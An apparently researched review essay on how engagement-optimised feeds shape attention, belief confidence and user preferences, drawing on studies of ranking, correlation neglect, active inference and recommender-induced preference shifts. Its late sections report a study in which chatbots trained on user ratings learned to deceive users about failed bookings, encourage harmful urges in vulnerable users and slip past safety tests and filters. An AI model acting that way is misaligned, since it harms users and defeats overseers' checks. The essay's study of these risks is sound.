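One possible remedy is to rank posts by whether users say they want more like them, instead of by users' reactions. Milli and colleagues tried this in an exploratory analysis of the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty.

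Hostility fell along with anger, but almost entirely because users saw fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and users did not feel detectably better about their opponents after reading the tweets. A feed that follows people's stated wishes could therefore show them fewer opposing views but about as many attacks on the people who hold those views.

A small change to the ranking avoided much of this problem. Many tweets had equal scores, and the researchers had originally ordered these at random. When they put the less hostile of the tied tweets first instead, hostile content fell sharply and users did not see more from their own side.

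Both versions had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. A platform could search a far larger pool for civil posts from the other side, and users might welcome them. It would also need to ask users what they want much more often than most platforms do.

### The effect of position

Once a feed has scored its posts, their order affects which ones people open. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 585 American Reddit users. Participants saw screenshots of ten posts from r/popular, Reddit's feed of trending posts, and chose one to three they wanted to read more about. The researchers rotated the same ten posts through each position, so a post's rank changed while its content stayed the same.

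A post at the top had about two-thirds higher odds of being selected than the same post in the bottom half. A participant's interest in the topic had a smaller effect, raising the odds by 40%. In raw counts, the top position received 13% of all choices, while each of the bottom five received between 8% and 10%.

Only 27 of the 585 participants said that position had influenced their choices, while 550 mentioned the content. Position had no detectable effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought a post was. Showing the numbers of upvotes and comments in the screenshots made no difference either.

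Position probably has a larger effect in a real feed than in this task, because participants had two minutes to look at ten posts and had to choose at least one. In ordinary use, people can stop scrolling after three posts and never see the ninth.

### When reactions change the ranking

If clicks raise a post's rank and a higher rank brings more clicks, a small early lead can grow. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) models this loop and tests it on people.

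In their model, users choose from a list of ten news articles about the same event. Both the users and the articles' outlets have a position on a five-point scale from left to right. Two settings determine how the list changes:

- **Engagement reward (η).** A click adds 1 point to an article's popularity. If the user also likes or shares the article, it gets η further points.
- **Personalisation (λ).** Left, centre and right users each have their own ranking. Clicks, likes and shares from outside a group count for only 1 − λ of their normal value in that group's ranking. At λ = 0 everyone sees the same list, and at λ = 1 each group's list ignores the other groups.

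The researchers first gave 432 Americans randomly ordered lists of articles to see what they would click, like or share. Moving an article up one place made it 1.09 times as likely to be clicked, so an article was about 2.2 times as likely to be clicked in first place as in tenth. People preferred outlets that shared their position. After clicking, about half of the users at either end of the scale said they would like or share the article, compared with 30% to 40% of other users.

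In the second experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed as participants clicked. Some saw a neutral version, with one shared ranking that counted only clicks. Others saw a fully personalised version, in which a like or share added 100 points.

The neutral version favoured centrist articles, which had an average position of 2.4, compared with 7.7 for articles from the outlets furthest to the right. In the personalised ranking for right-leaning users, those outlets' articles rose to 3.2 and centrist ones fell to 5.5. The ranking for left-leaning users also shifted towards the outlets furthest to the left. Left- and right-leaning participants clicked on their own side's most partisan articles about 20% more often than in the neutral version. Centrist users' choices did not change significantly.

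The most partisan users drive this process because they like and share more. The items they choose rise in the ranking, and more moderate users on the same side then click on whatever is near the top. The group's reading can shift this way without any individual becoming more extreme.

The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how strong the effect is on a real platform. It compared two extreme settings, and one like or share outweighed a hundred clicks without either. It also changed personalisation and the engagement reward together, so only the simulations can separate their effects. The simulations suggest that personalisation has the stronger effect on polarisation, meaning the gap between what left- and right-leaning users click on.

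The "extreme" category was also broad, because it included outlets that the news comparison site Ground News rates simply as "left" or "right". The researchers ran each version only three times per topic, which was too few to test the differences between whole runs. Their results did hold when they grouped consecutive clicks into blocks of up to 50.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would prioritise "meaningful social interactions". D'Ignazi and colleagues describe the update as giving more weight to comments, shares and reactions, and less to interactions with strangers, small pages and groups whose members were not friends. They interpret this as increasing both the engagement reward and personalisation, although they did not test this interpretation on Facebook data.

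Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as good for users' well-being and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal published internal documents in which Facebook's researchers warned that the new ranking rewarded outrage, and that publishers and political parties were adapting their posts to it. The company replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions. Zuckerberg added that Facebook had made the change knowing that people would spend less time on the site.

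A fall in time spent does not refute the researchers' warning, though, because a platform can accept some loss of time spent while rewarding the posts that people argue about most.

### From exposure to belief

Suppose X logs that the woman saw the stranger's accusation, spent 20 seconds on it and replied. The log entry could look the same whether she agreed with the stranger or corrected a false figure. Clicks are just as ambiguous, since people sometimes open a partisan article to find out what their opponents think. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt, but only right after each tweet, and they caution that these feelings may not last.

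Participants in Chan and colleagues' experiment trusted a post equally wherever it appeared in the list, but they were less likely to choose it for further reading when it was low down. The lack of an effect on trust therefore does not rule out an effect on belief. If the accusation comes first and the reporter's summary comes ninth, the woman might read only the accusation, even if she would have judged both fairly. Her estimate of the risk to shops could then rise even though she trusts the stranger no more than she would have anyway.

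Her belief could also stay the same, if she already knew the figures or discounts what strangers say. A record of what she saw does not show whether or how her belief changed. To find out, researchers need to assign people to different feeds at random and then measure what they believe.

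## How can holding attention change how firmly people believe?

The longer a feed holds the attention of the woman with the parking question, the more posts she reads. These posts should make her surer only to the extent that they contain new information, but she may mistake repetition for fresh evidence and become surer without good reason. She might instead scroll all evening until she finds one good article that settles the question, in which case her confidence is justified but she has lost the evening. Mathematical models can describe both cases, though most of this work is still theoretical.

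### How evidence adds up

Suppose she is estimating how many shops the charge would close. A bell curve can represent her belief, with its peak at her best guess and its width showing how unsure she is. A narrow curve has high precision, since precision is 1 divided by the variance. If the new evidence is also an estimate with a bell-shaped error, Bayes' rule reduces to two formulas:

new mean = (old precision × old mean + evidence precision × evidence) ÷ (old precision + evidence precision)

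new precision = old precision + evidence precision

The new best guess is an average of the old belief and the evidence, weighted by their precisions. The new precision is the sum of the two. Say she expects 4 closures with a precision of 1, which makes her about 95% sure the number is between 2 and 6. She then reads a report with an estimate of 8 closures, also with a precision of 1. Her new estimate should be 6, with a precision of 2. If the report had a precision of 3, her new estimate should be 7, with a precision of 4.

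*Social uncertainty in the digital world* (Ferguson, Turner and Orben, 2024) describes the same rule for beliefs about other people. The vaguer the evidence, the less it shifts a belief and the less certainty it adds. In this simple model, even a report that contradicts a person's belief leaves them more certain, because the formula treats the report's reliability as known.

### Counting shared evidence as independent

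The precisions of different pieces of evidence add only if their errors are independent. Ten shopkeepers who each studied their own accounts might make independent errors, but if they had all heard the same rumour instead, they would tend to be wrong in the same direction.

Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. She reads ten posts, each with a precision of 1, and the errors of any two posts have a correlation of 0.5. For n estimates with a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is:

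(1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ n

For the ten posts, the variance of the average is (1 + 9 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.55. Its precision is 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8, so the ten posts together carry less information than two independent ones. If she starts with a precision of 1, she should end at about 2.8, but she ends at 11 if she counts the posts as independent.

| Posts read | Her precision if she counts them as independent | The precision they warrant |
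|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 101 | 3.0 |

Half of each post's error variance is shared with the other posts, so reading more of them cannot average that half out. The warranted precision of her belief therefore never exceeds 3, but the precision she assigns to it rises with every post. This gap widens the longer the feed keeps her reading.

Her best guess also moves too far. If she started at 4 closures and the ten posts predict 8 on average, she should now expect about 6.6, with a 95% range of 5.4 to 7.7. If she counts the posts as independent, she instead expects 7.6, with a 95% range of 7.0 to 8.2. Over many questions like this one, her 95% ranges would contain the truth only about 61% of the time.

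Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. A feed makes it easy to commit, because the reader sees ten people but not the rumour they are all repeating. Engagement-based ranking can also narrow the range of sources. In the experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, personalised lists drew left- and right-leaning users towards their own side's outlets. Outlets that share a political position may well share errors too. A chatbot that echoes its user's opinion raises a similar problem, because its agreement depends on what she already thought.

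The example shows the effect of the mistake but not how many readers make it. Readers' actual confidence is unlikely to rise in a straight line, as it does in the middle column of the table, because repetition had a diminishing effect in the experiments that Allred and colleagues reviewed. Some readers may distrust everything they see on a feed and learn too little from it.

### Attention as a weight on evidence

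Using the formulas requires deciding how precise each piece of evidence is. Active inference, a theory of the brain developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, describes how a brain might do this. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report and tries to reduce the prediction error, which is the difference between the prediction and the signal. It can do so by changing its internal model of the world, as when someone gets used to feeling cold, or by acting, as when they fetch a blanket.

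The brain also weights each prediction error by its estimated reliability, or precision. *Active inference and psychodynamics* (2025) describes how high-precision errors drive changes to the model, while the brain may effectively ignore low-precision ones. In this account, attention is largely the process of turning these weights up or down. Slagter and van Moorselaar (2021), in *Attention and distraction in the predictive brain*, explain distraction in the same way, arguing that things capture attention because the brain is always predicting which signals will provide precise information for what it is trying to do.

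These estimates of reliability can be wrong. Suppose the woman watches a video of a tearful shopkeeper predicting 8 closures. She should give it a precision of 1, but it is so vivid that she gives it 4. Starting from 4 closures and a precision of 1, she should move to 6 with a precision of 2. Instead she moves to 7.2 with a precision of 5, so seeing one post once has made her much too sure.

Features of a platform can change how reliable a signal seems. Ferguson and colleagues point out that an unanswered message is very uncertain evidence about a friend's state of mind, since the friend could be angry or asleep, but counts of likes and followers give unusually clear evidence about social status. They predict that people online will rely more on information about status when they try to understand others. They have not tested this prediction, but it suggests how four thousand likes on a claim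 about the parking charge could mislead the woman. The likes show precisely how popular the claim is but are only weak evidence that it is true.

People also choose what to look at based partly on what they already believe. In *A World Unto Itself*, Vasil, Badcock and colleagues (2020) apply active inference to conversation. They propose that humans have evolved to expect other minds to resemble their own, and that they communicate in ways that produce evidence for this belief. A reader could create a similar loop if her view of the parking charge leads her to follow only people who share it, and their posts then support her view.

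However, the precision of a brain signal is different from how firmly someone holds an opinion. Vasil and colleagues explain that "beliefs" in active inference are probabilities that the brain processes below the level of the person, not propositions that the person would assert. Increasing the weight of a visual signal for half a second may have no effect on an opinion about parking.

### Skewed evidence and easily resolved uncertainty

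*Digital Being* (White, Clark and Miller, 2024) uses active inference to explain how social media might harm people and why people find it hard to stop using it. Its argument has two parts, one about the quality of the evidence and one about the pleasure of resolving uncertainty.

First, some platforms are "bad-evidence generators". Offline, people build their model of the world from surroundings that nobody has filtered, so the model is usually accurate enough to be useful. Online, they see selected and edited pictures of other people's lives. If they build these into their model, they start to predict more beauty, wealth and approval than the offline world provides. They then have to change the world to fit their predictions, for instance through cosmetic surgery, or live with constant prediction errors. White and colleagues suggest that someone who keeps failing to reduce these errors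 may learn to expect failure, which resembles active-inference accounts of depression.

In these accounts, depression involves a kind of rigidity. Expectations would normally fall after repeated disappointments, but heavy exposure to unrealistic content could hold them in place. This would require online evidence to outweigh the person's offline experience, and White and colleagues don't measure how much influence either has. They cite experiments in which labelling images as digitally altered did not change how the images made people feel, which supports their view that knowing content is unrealistic may not protect people from it. But feeling worse about one's body is different from believing a false claim about the world, and it is unclear whether a label on a misleading post about the parking charge would be just as ineffective.

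White and colleagues also argue that people stay on feeds because it feels good to reduce prediction errors faster than expected. People therefore look for uncertainty they can manage, like that of a jigsaw puzzle. Something completely predictable is boring, and something hopelessly uncertain is frustrating. A feed supplies a steady stream of small uncertainties that a swipe resolves. A notification shows that someone has reacted, but the user finds out only later who it was and what they wrote. White and colleagues compare swiping to refresh a feed with pulling the arm of a slot machine, and cite research on problem gamblers in which anticipating a reward produced the strongest dopamine response.

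Online games are hard for this theory to explain. World of Warcraft gives its players rewards, social contact and an unrealistic self-image, yet they do not usually end up wanting to look like their orc characters. White and colleagues argue that players treat the game as a separate world with its own rules, whereas Instagram is presented as a picture of real life, so the expectations it creates "seep" into life offline. By this reasoning, expectations created by posts about a real town's shops should seep easily. But White and colleagues chose realism as the explanation by comparing cases whose outcomes they already knew. A stronger test would be to use realism to predict which new platforms will cause problems.

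They present this as a framework, not as proof of harm. They describe the research on social media and mental health as mixed, with small correlations, many poor-quality studies, crude measures such as total screen time, and little work outside richer countries. They think a theory is still worth having because many people report bad experiences, some platforms are designed to be addictive, and researchers in the field have blamed some of its problems on a lack of theory. Those are good reasons to develop a theory, but they are not evidence that this one is right. How often overuse occurs is a separate question.

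In *Adversarial inference*, Bruineberg also applies these ideas to the attention economy, asking why digital technologies make it hard for people to attend to what matters to them.

### Tests of the active-inference account

A later review that bears on parts of the argument, *Active Inference in Psychology and Psychiatry* (2024), proposes comparing how the brains of depressed and non-depressed people respond to unexpected social events. It reports indirect support from similar studies, but says the wider theory needs more sophisticated experiments, which it calls an "outstanding challenge".

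*Selective observation following betrayal shapes the social inference landscape* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants controlled an avatar and tried to work out an opponent's intentions. After repeated betrayals, they judged the opponent to be more competitive than the evidence warranted, and eye tracking showed that they looked more at the opponent and less at their own avatar. Unexpected help did not produce an equally strong bias in the other direction. The researchers also trained a neural network on the task and found that redirecting what it observed could reverse its sensitivity to betrayal.

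This supports the general idea that selective attention can make a biased belief worse. However, the human participants' gaze shifted after their judgements did, so their beliefs may have directed their attention at least as much as their attention shaped their beliefs. The task also involved only one opponent and no feed or ranking.

Researchers could test White and colleagues' account directly by randomly assigning people to more or less curated feeds for some weeks. They would then give both groups the same offline evidence and measure how far each group's expectations moved. If the account is right, expectations should move less in the group with the more curated feed.

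### A platform that keeps a rational user waiting

In *Engagement Maximization*, Hébert and Zhong (2026) model a platform that chooses what information to send a user in order to hold as much of her attention as possible. White and colleagues' users learn from misleading evidence, but this user does not make that mistake. She knows how the platform behaves, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and can leave at any time.

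In the 2022 version of the paper, Hébert and Zhong work through an example with two possible states of the world. In the parking example, the charge would either close shops or not, and the woman initially gives each a 50% chance. She must decide whether to sign a petition against the charge. She gains 1 if her decision fits the facts and loses 1 if it does not. She also loses 2 for each unit of time she spends waiting.

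The platform sends a signal that arrives at a random moment and is right with probability p. She can absorb only one unit of information per unit of time, so a more accurate signal has to be rarer. The amount of information in the signal is the fall in her uncertainty, measured by Shannon's entropy, H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Her average wait and her net value are then:

average wait = ln 2 − H(p)

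net value = (2p − 1) − 2 × average wait

If she could choose, she would take a signal that is right 73% of the time and arrives after 0.11 units of time on average. Her expected gain from a better decision is 0.46, but she loses 0.22 by waiting, which leaves 0.24. The platform can instead send a rarer signal that is right 92% of the time and keeps her about 3.6 times as long. Her expected gain from a better decision is then 0.83, but she loses 0.81 by waiting, which leaves about 0.02.

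| Signal | Right | Average wait | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own choice | 73.1% | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Rarer signal | 91.6% | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Platform's best | 92.4% | 0.42 | 0 |

The last row follows from setting her net value to zero. If a unit of time were an hour, her own choice would take about 7 minutes on average, and the platform's best signal would take about 25 minutes.

She stays because waiting doesn't change her situation. Until the signal arrives, she has learned nothing, her belief is still at 50%, and she expects the remaining wait to be as long as it was at the start. If opening the feed was worthwhile, continuing still is. The platform sends mostly irrelevant content, with an occasional item that settles the question, a strategy Hébert and Zhong call dilution.

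### The theorem and its limits

Hébert and Zhong prove that the platform's best strategy leaves the user no better off, on average, than if she had received no information. Because she is free to leave, the platform cannot make her worse off either.

Second, she ends with more extreme beliefs than she would have chosen. With two possible states, her beliefs end up closer to 0% or 100%. With more states, they fall outside the range spanned by the beliefs at which she would have stopped. There are exceptions when no information would be worth her time, when she would have chosen to become certain anyway, or when the platform's gain from further learning drops abruptly at exactly the point where she would have stopped.

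The results depend on strong assumptions. The platform knows the user's preferences perfectly and controls everything she learns. She processes information at a limited rate, and becoming certain would take more time than it is worth to her. She also has only one platform, so she cannot switch to a rival that answers faster. Hébert and Zhong study several changes to this setting, some of which weaken the results considerably.

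Ruling out sudden jumps in belief changes the results most. If there are two possible states and the user's belief can only move gradually, the platform can do no better than give her the information she would have chosen, and she keeps the full benefit. With more than two states, the platform and user may again want different things. The first theorem therefore depends on the platform being able to hold back information and release it in large pieces. Hébert and Zhong interpret these pieces as articles with sensational claims, which move a reader a lot or not at all, but in the model the claims have to be informative because a reader who knew that the platform exaggerated would discount them.

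If the user can absorb unlimited information, she wants to learn the truth immediately. The platform makes her wait for it, and again she gains nothing overall. But she ends up certain, as she would if she had chosen for herself, so the result about extreme beliefs no longer holds. In the parking example, the wait would average half a unit of time.

When waiting becomes more burdensome over time, as it would for someone who should be going to bed, Hébert and Zhong can prove their results only under additional symmetry assumptions. In their example, later signals are less accurate because the person will no longer wait as long for good ones. They know of no reason the results would fail in less symmetrical cases, but have not proved them there.

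The outcome also depends on how the platform measures engagement. If all attention is equally profitable, the platform gives the user only relevant information, but more of it than she wants. If it earns money only from attention to irrelevant material, such as sponsored posts, then under the entropy measure used in the example it gives her exactly the information about shops that she would have chosen. It also adds enough irrelevant content to use up the benefit of that information. She still loses time, but her belief about the parking charge is no more extreme than it would have been. A controller could therefore change how firmly its users believe things by changing which engagement it counts, even if it has no interest in their opinions.

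The theorem shows only that users are no worse off by their own estimate of the information's value, and Hébert and Zhong allow that this estimate may be wrong. Suppose the woman thinks that getting the petition right matters more than it does. She will wait until the delay has cancelled out the benefit she imagines, so she ends up worse off than if she had never opened the feed.

### When is the firmness warranted?

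In Hébert and Zhong's model, a user who ends up 92% sure is right 92% of the time. Her belief is more extreme than she would have chosen, but the evidence supports it, and her loss is the time she spent. Hébert and Zhong note that the same mathematics describes a teacher who gets a student to learn more than the student would have chosen to. In the example of the ten correlated posts, by contrast, the reader's precision of 11 is almost four times what the evidence warrants. She would be too sure even if she read the posts in two minutes.

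The model therefore does not explain political polarisation in the ordinary sense, though the 2022 version uses the word. If two users receive independent signals about the parking charge that are each right 73% of the time, they end up on opposite sides about 39% of the time. If the signals are right 92% of the time, that falls to about 15%. Fewer users disagree because more of them have found the right answer, but those who do disagree are further apart.

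Researchers could test whether people's firmness is warranted by asking how confident they are about claims that events will later settle, such as how many shops close within a year. Hébert and Zhong's users would be well calibrated, while people who count shared evidence as independent would be wrong too often when they felt sure. Some people are overconfident about everything, so researchers would also need to assign the feed at random to attribute overconfidence to it. This method cannot be used for beliefs about whether the charge is fair, because no later event will settle that.

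Confidence should also change differently during a session. The confidence of a user waiting for a decisive article should stay about the same until they find it and then jump, whereas a user who counts repeated posts as new evidence should become a little surer with each one.

Researchers could then tell readers that the ten posts came from one rumour. A reader who had already allowed for that would barely change her mind, while one who had not should become much less sure. Researchers could also give everyone new, independent evidence. Suppose a council survey with a precision of 5 predicts 4 closures. The reader who weighed the ten posts correctly should move from 6.6 closures to 4.9. The reader who treated them as independent would move only from 7.6 to 6.5, because she gives her earlier estimate more precision than the posts justify.

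Data on when people leave would help distinguish the theories of why they stay. In Hébert and Zhong's theory, a user leaves once she has her answer, so sessions should tend to end after an unusually informative post. In White and colleagues' theory, she enjoys resolving one small uncertainty after another, so a satisfying post should make her more likely to continue. If people come only for an answer, treating shared evidence as independent should shorten their visits, because they would feel sure sooner. Someone who has made up her mind about the parking charge and is still scrolling must be there for something else, such as entertainment, company or an argument.

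## Do optimised systems have an incentive to change their users?

In Hébert and Zhong's model, the user's preferences are fixed and the platform controls only what she learns. A real feed may also change what she wants, for example by showing the woman with the parking question so many quarrels that she starts to look for them. An induced preference shift is a change in a user's preferences caused by the system that serves her. If the system's reward depends on her reactions over days or weeks, it can raise that reward either by serving her better or by making her easier to satisfy.

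### A two-day example

Suppose a feed shows a user one post a day for two days, and its reward is her expected number of clicks. Today she is 50% likely to click a reporter's summary and 40% likely to click a stranger's accusation. Seeing a summary leaves her tastes unchanged, but seeing an accusation makes her 80% likely to click another tomorrow.

| Posts shown | Clicks today | Clicks tomorrow | Total |
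|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, then summary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Accusation, then accusation | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A short-sighted recommender, which counts only the next click, shows the summary on both days. A long-horizon recommender counts both clicks, so it shows the accusations. If tomorrow's click counts for a fraction γ of today's, the accusations score higher when 0.4 + 0.8γ is greater than 0.5 + 0.5γ, that is, when γ is above one third.

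Training makes the long-horizon recommender more likely to show a sequence of posts if that sequence brought more clicks, which doesn't require any concept of her tastes. The feed could also reach 1.2 expected clicks by finding better summaries that she was 60% likely to click each day, so the reward does not distinguish between serving her better and changing her.

The example assumes that one post can change her tastes, and that the system shows enough accusations during training to learn about the later gain. A short-sighted recommender can change her tastes too. If she were 60% likely to click the accusation today, the recommender would show it to her for that reason, and her tastes would shift as a side effect. But it has no incentive to give up a click today to cause that shift.

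### Hidden incentives

A company might therefore keep its recommender short-sighted. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether this works. They start with a news feed whose performance depends on how accurately it predicts clicks. The feed can improve by predicting better, but also by changing readers' interests or driving away readers who are hard to predict. They call these last two effects auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the algorithm would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training.

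One test is a game in which a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but costs a full point in the next. Always defecting therefore loses half a point per round, while always cooperating earns 0. A learner that counts only the current round should defect, and with a standard training method it did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often began to cooperate because the selection process revealed the long-term incentive, even though each learner still trained only on the current round's reward. Q-learning, another short-sighted method, kept cooperating in three of five runs without any selection, because its current choice tended to match its previous one.

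A company does something similar to population-based training if it tests several versions of a ranking for a month and keeps the one with the most active users. Each version may optimise only for short-term results, but one that had made its users easier to please would have an advantage.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news feed in which seeing an article always increased a reader's interest in its topic. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. As a remedy, the researchers rotated learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from changes it had caused. This largely worked in the game but not in the news feed.

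### What should count as a safe shift?

Another approach is to predict, before launching a recommender, how it would change its users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of users choosing items from lists. The model predicted users' preferences from these choices alone almost as well as a method that was given the exact rules by which those preferences changed.

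Deciding whether a predicted shift is unwanted requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use two, which they call "safe shifts". In the first, the user's preferences stay as they were at the start. In the second, her preferences change as they would have under a random feed, which approximates having no recommender. The researchers then ask how much a user with these baseline preferences would have valued the items she actually chose.

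The table shows average scores for three recommenders in their simulation. The third received a penalty during training if its users moved away from the baselines.

| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Her initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Her preferences after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

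The long-horizon recommender produced 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its items had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but a company that depends on advertising probably would not.

Neither baseline is neutral. If a good explainer gets the woman interested in council budgets, her new interest counts as a deviation from the first baseline. An earlier feed may also have partly shaped her initial preferences. A random feed, like a chronological one, still favours people who post often. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare her with someone who could see all the content and choose freely, but nobody can collect data on such a person. They present safe shifts as a cautious way to flag recommenders for investigation, and accept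 that it will flag some harmless ones.

They also designed their simulation so that manipulating users would increase engagement. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage, and the long-horizon recommender moved users towards those preferences. The same opportunity may not exist with real users. The learned model also overestimated the unpenalised long-horizon recommender's combined score, at 8.91 when the true score was 6.33, but still ranked that recommender below the penalised one.

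### When the controller wants the shift

In these studies, the shift is a by-product of pursuing clicks or accuracy. Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), simulates a controller who intends the shift. The simulated users have political beliefs between −1 (far left) and 1 (far right). Content close to a user's belief pulls the belief towards it, while distant content pushes the belief away. Users who see too little they want to click may leave.

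Sparr trained one recommender on all clicks, a second only on clicks on far-left or far-right content, and a third only on clicks on moderate content, then tested each on the same 1,000 simulated users. The second, polarising recommender moved users' beliefs into two clusters, near −0.8 and 0.8. It first showed moderate users content that matched their views, which raised their engagement and made them easier to influence, and then showed them extreme content. It also showed far-left posts to users who leaned right, because those posts pushed them further right.

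| Recommender | Recommendations clicked | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all clicks | 60% | 15% |
| Polarising | 59% | 18% |
| Depolarising | 51% | 23% |

Sparr considers these losses a strong argument against deploying such a system. However, an owner with a political aim might accept a one-point fall in clicks. The recommender trained on all clicks shifted beliefs little on average and left fewer users with extreme views, so long-horizon training doesn't have to radicalise people. These results depend on formulas Sparr wrote himself, without data from real users.

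### Evidence from deployed recommenders

Companies optimise for the long term. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes prototypes developed at Spotify that target outcomes over several weeks or months. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (2022), listed on Google Research's *Minmin Chen* page, describes a general move towards goals such as return visits and explains that these are hard to optimise because the events are sparse and the signal is noisy. A system may therefore have an incentive to change its users without learning to act on it.

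It is also hard to tell from real data whether users changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment on a large short-video platform in 2022. Between 1 and 5 a.m. for a week, the platform showed a random group of users boosted videos of celebrities urging people to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% in this group and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign. The boost affected at most about one in 400 of the videos each user received per day.

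The videos might have given people a taste for celebrities, or the recommender might have detected a taste they already had. To tell which, Luo and colleagues examined what the feed recommended and what share of it people played. Recommendations shifted towards categories related to celebrity content, such as games and anime. People also played a larger share of what they saw, but the increase was spread across categories, with no detectable link to celebrity content. Live streams, which a different system selects, gained no viewing time. The researchers conclude that the recommender mainly learned what users already liked, though they cannot fully rule out that the users changed.

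The sleep experiment is evidence that a feed learned to serve people's tastes better by its own measure, and that they lost sleep as a result. It does not show that the feed learned to change those tastes. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how often harmful preference shifts occur in practice, and the experiment does not answer that question.

### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up feedback

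A chatbot can raise its ratings by producing replies that get an immediate thumbs-up, without changing anyone's tastes over weeks. Some users reward replies that are bad for them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a model learns from such users.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, played by other language models, who rated its replies. The researchers then trained it on these ratings and repeated the process with the updated model. They chose four settings where they expected problems.

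| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | To encourage the urge and leave out the dangers |
| Booking | Hearing that a trip is booked, although the booking tool has failed | To claim success or discourage the trip |
| Advice | A good experience after trying something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out risks so that the user tries it |
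| Politics | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Larger models behaved similarly, including a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma-2, which is over three times the size of the Llama model.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies, which is implausible for therapy, where many people value hard truths. The researchers therefore made only some users exploitable, describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. When just 2% of users were exploitable, the model still learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions did not call the exploitable users gullible. Because the model could distinguish the groups, it lost no approval from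 one by exploiting the other.

### Why tests and safeguards missed it

A test that averages over ordinary conversations will barely detect behaviour that affects 2% of users. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity and found that their harmful models often scored about the same as the original model. When 2% of users were exploitable, the scores did not differ.

They then tried two safeguards. The first mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the models' test scores, which could give a developer false confidence. In the second, another language model removed conversations it flagged as harmful before the chatbot trained on them. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped claiming false successes and switched to a subtler deception.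 It talked users out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The researchers also had a model write out its reasoning before replying. It usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, even though its training had not involved written reasoning. Such reasoning is weak evidence of intent because it may not reflect how a model reaches its answers, though a developer who read it might be reassured.

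The study did not involve real users, and the researchers concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. They argue that the results still matter if a small minority of real people give feedback like this, which seems plausible. It is less certain that a chatbot could identify those people as reliably from ordinary conversation as from a written description. Most of the behaviour exploited weaknesses that users already had. In the therapy setting, each conversation was a single exchange, so the model could not have learned to make a user more dependent over months. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm.

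Later papers study related risks. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) find that misaligned behaviour emerges when models compete for simulated audiences. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tests for manipulation directly, in experiments with people in the US, the UK and India. It measures both how often a model uses manipulative techniques and whether they work, so it could detect a harmful model that passes a sycophancy test. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) is about detecting manipulation aimed at vulnerable users of AI assistants.

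### Training on real users' feedback

Meta has tried a similar method on real people. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes using the heart emoji that people can add to the Meta AI chatbot's replies. The researchers chose it partly because new users who gave more hearts were more likely to still be active in their second week. Only about 0.1% of replies received a heart, so they trained a model to predict which replies would, and used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety.

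They then randomly assigned users to different versions of the chatbot. With a low weight on predicted hearts, real hearts rose by 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. With a higher weight, hearts rose by 28% and helpfulness fell by 16%. The replies became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The prediction model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals.

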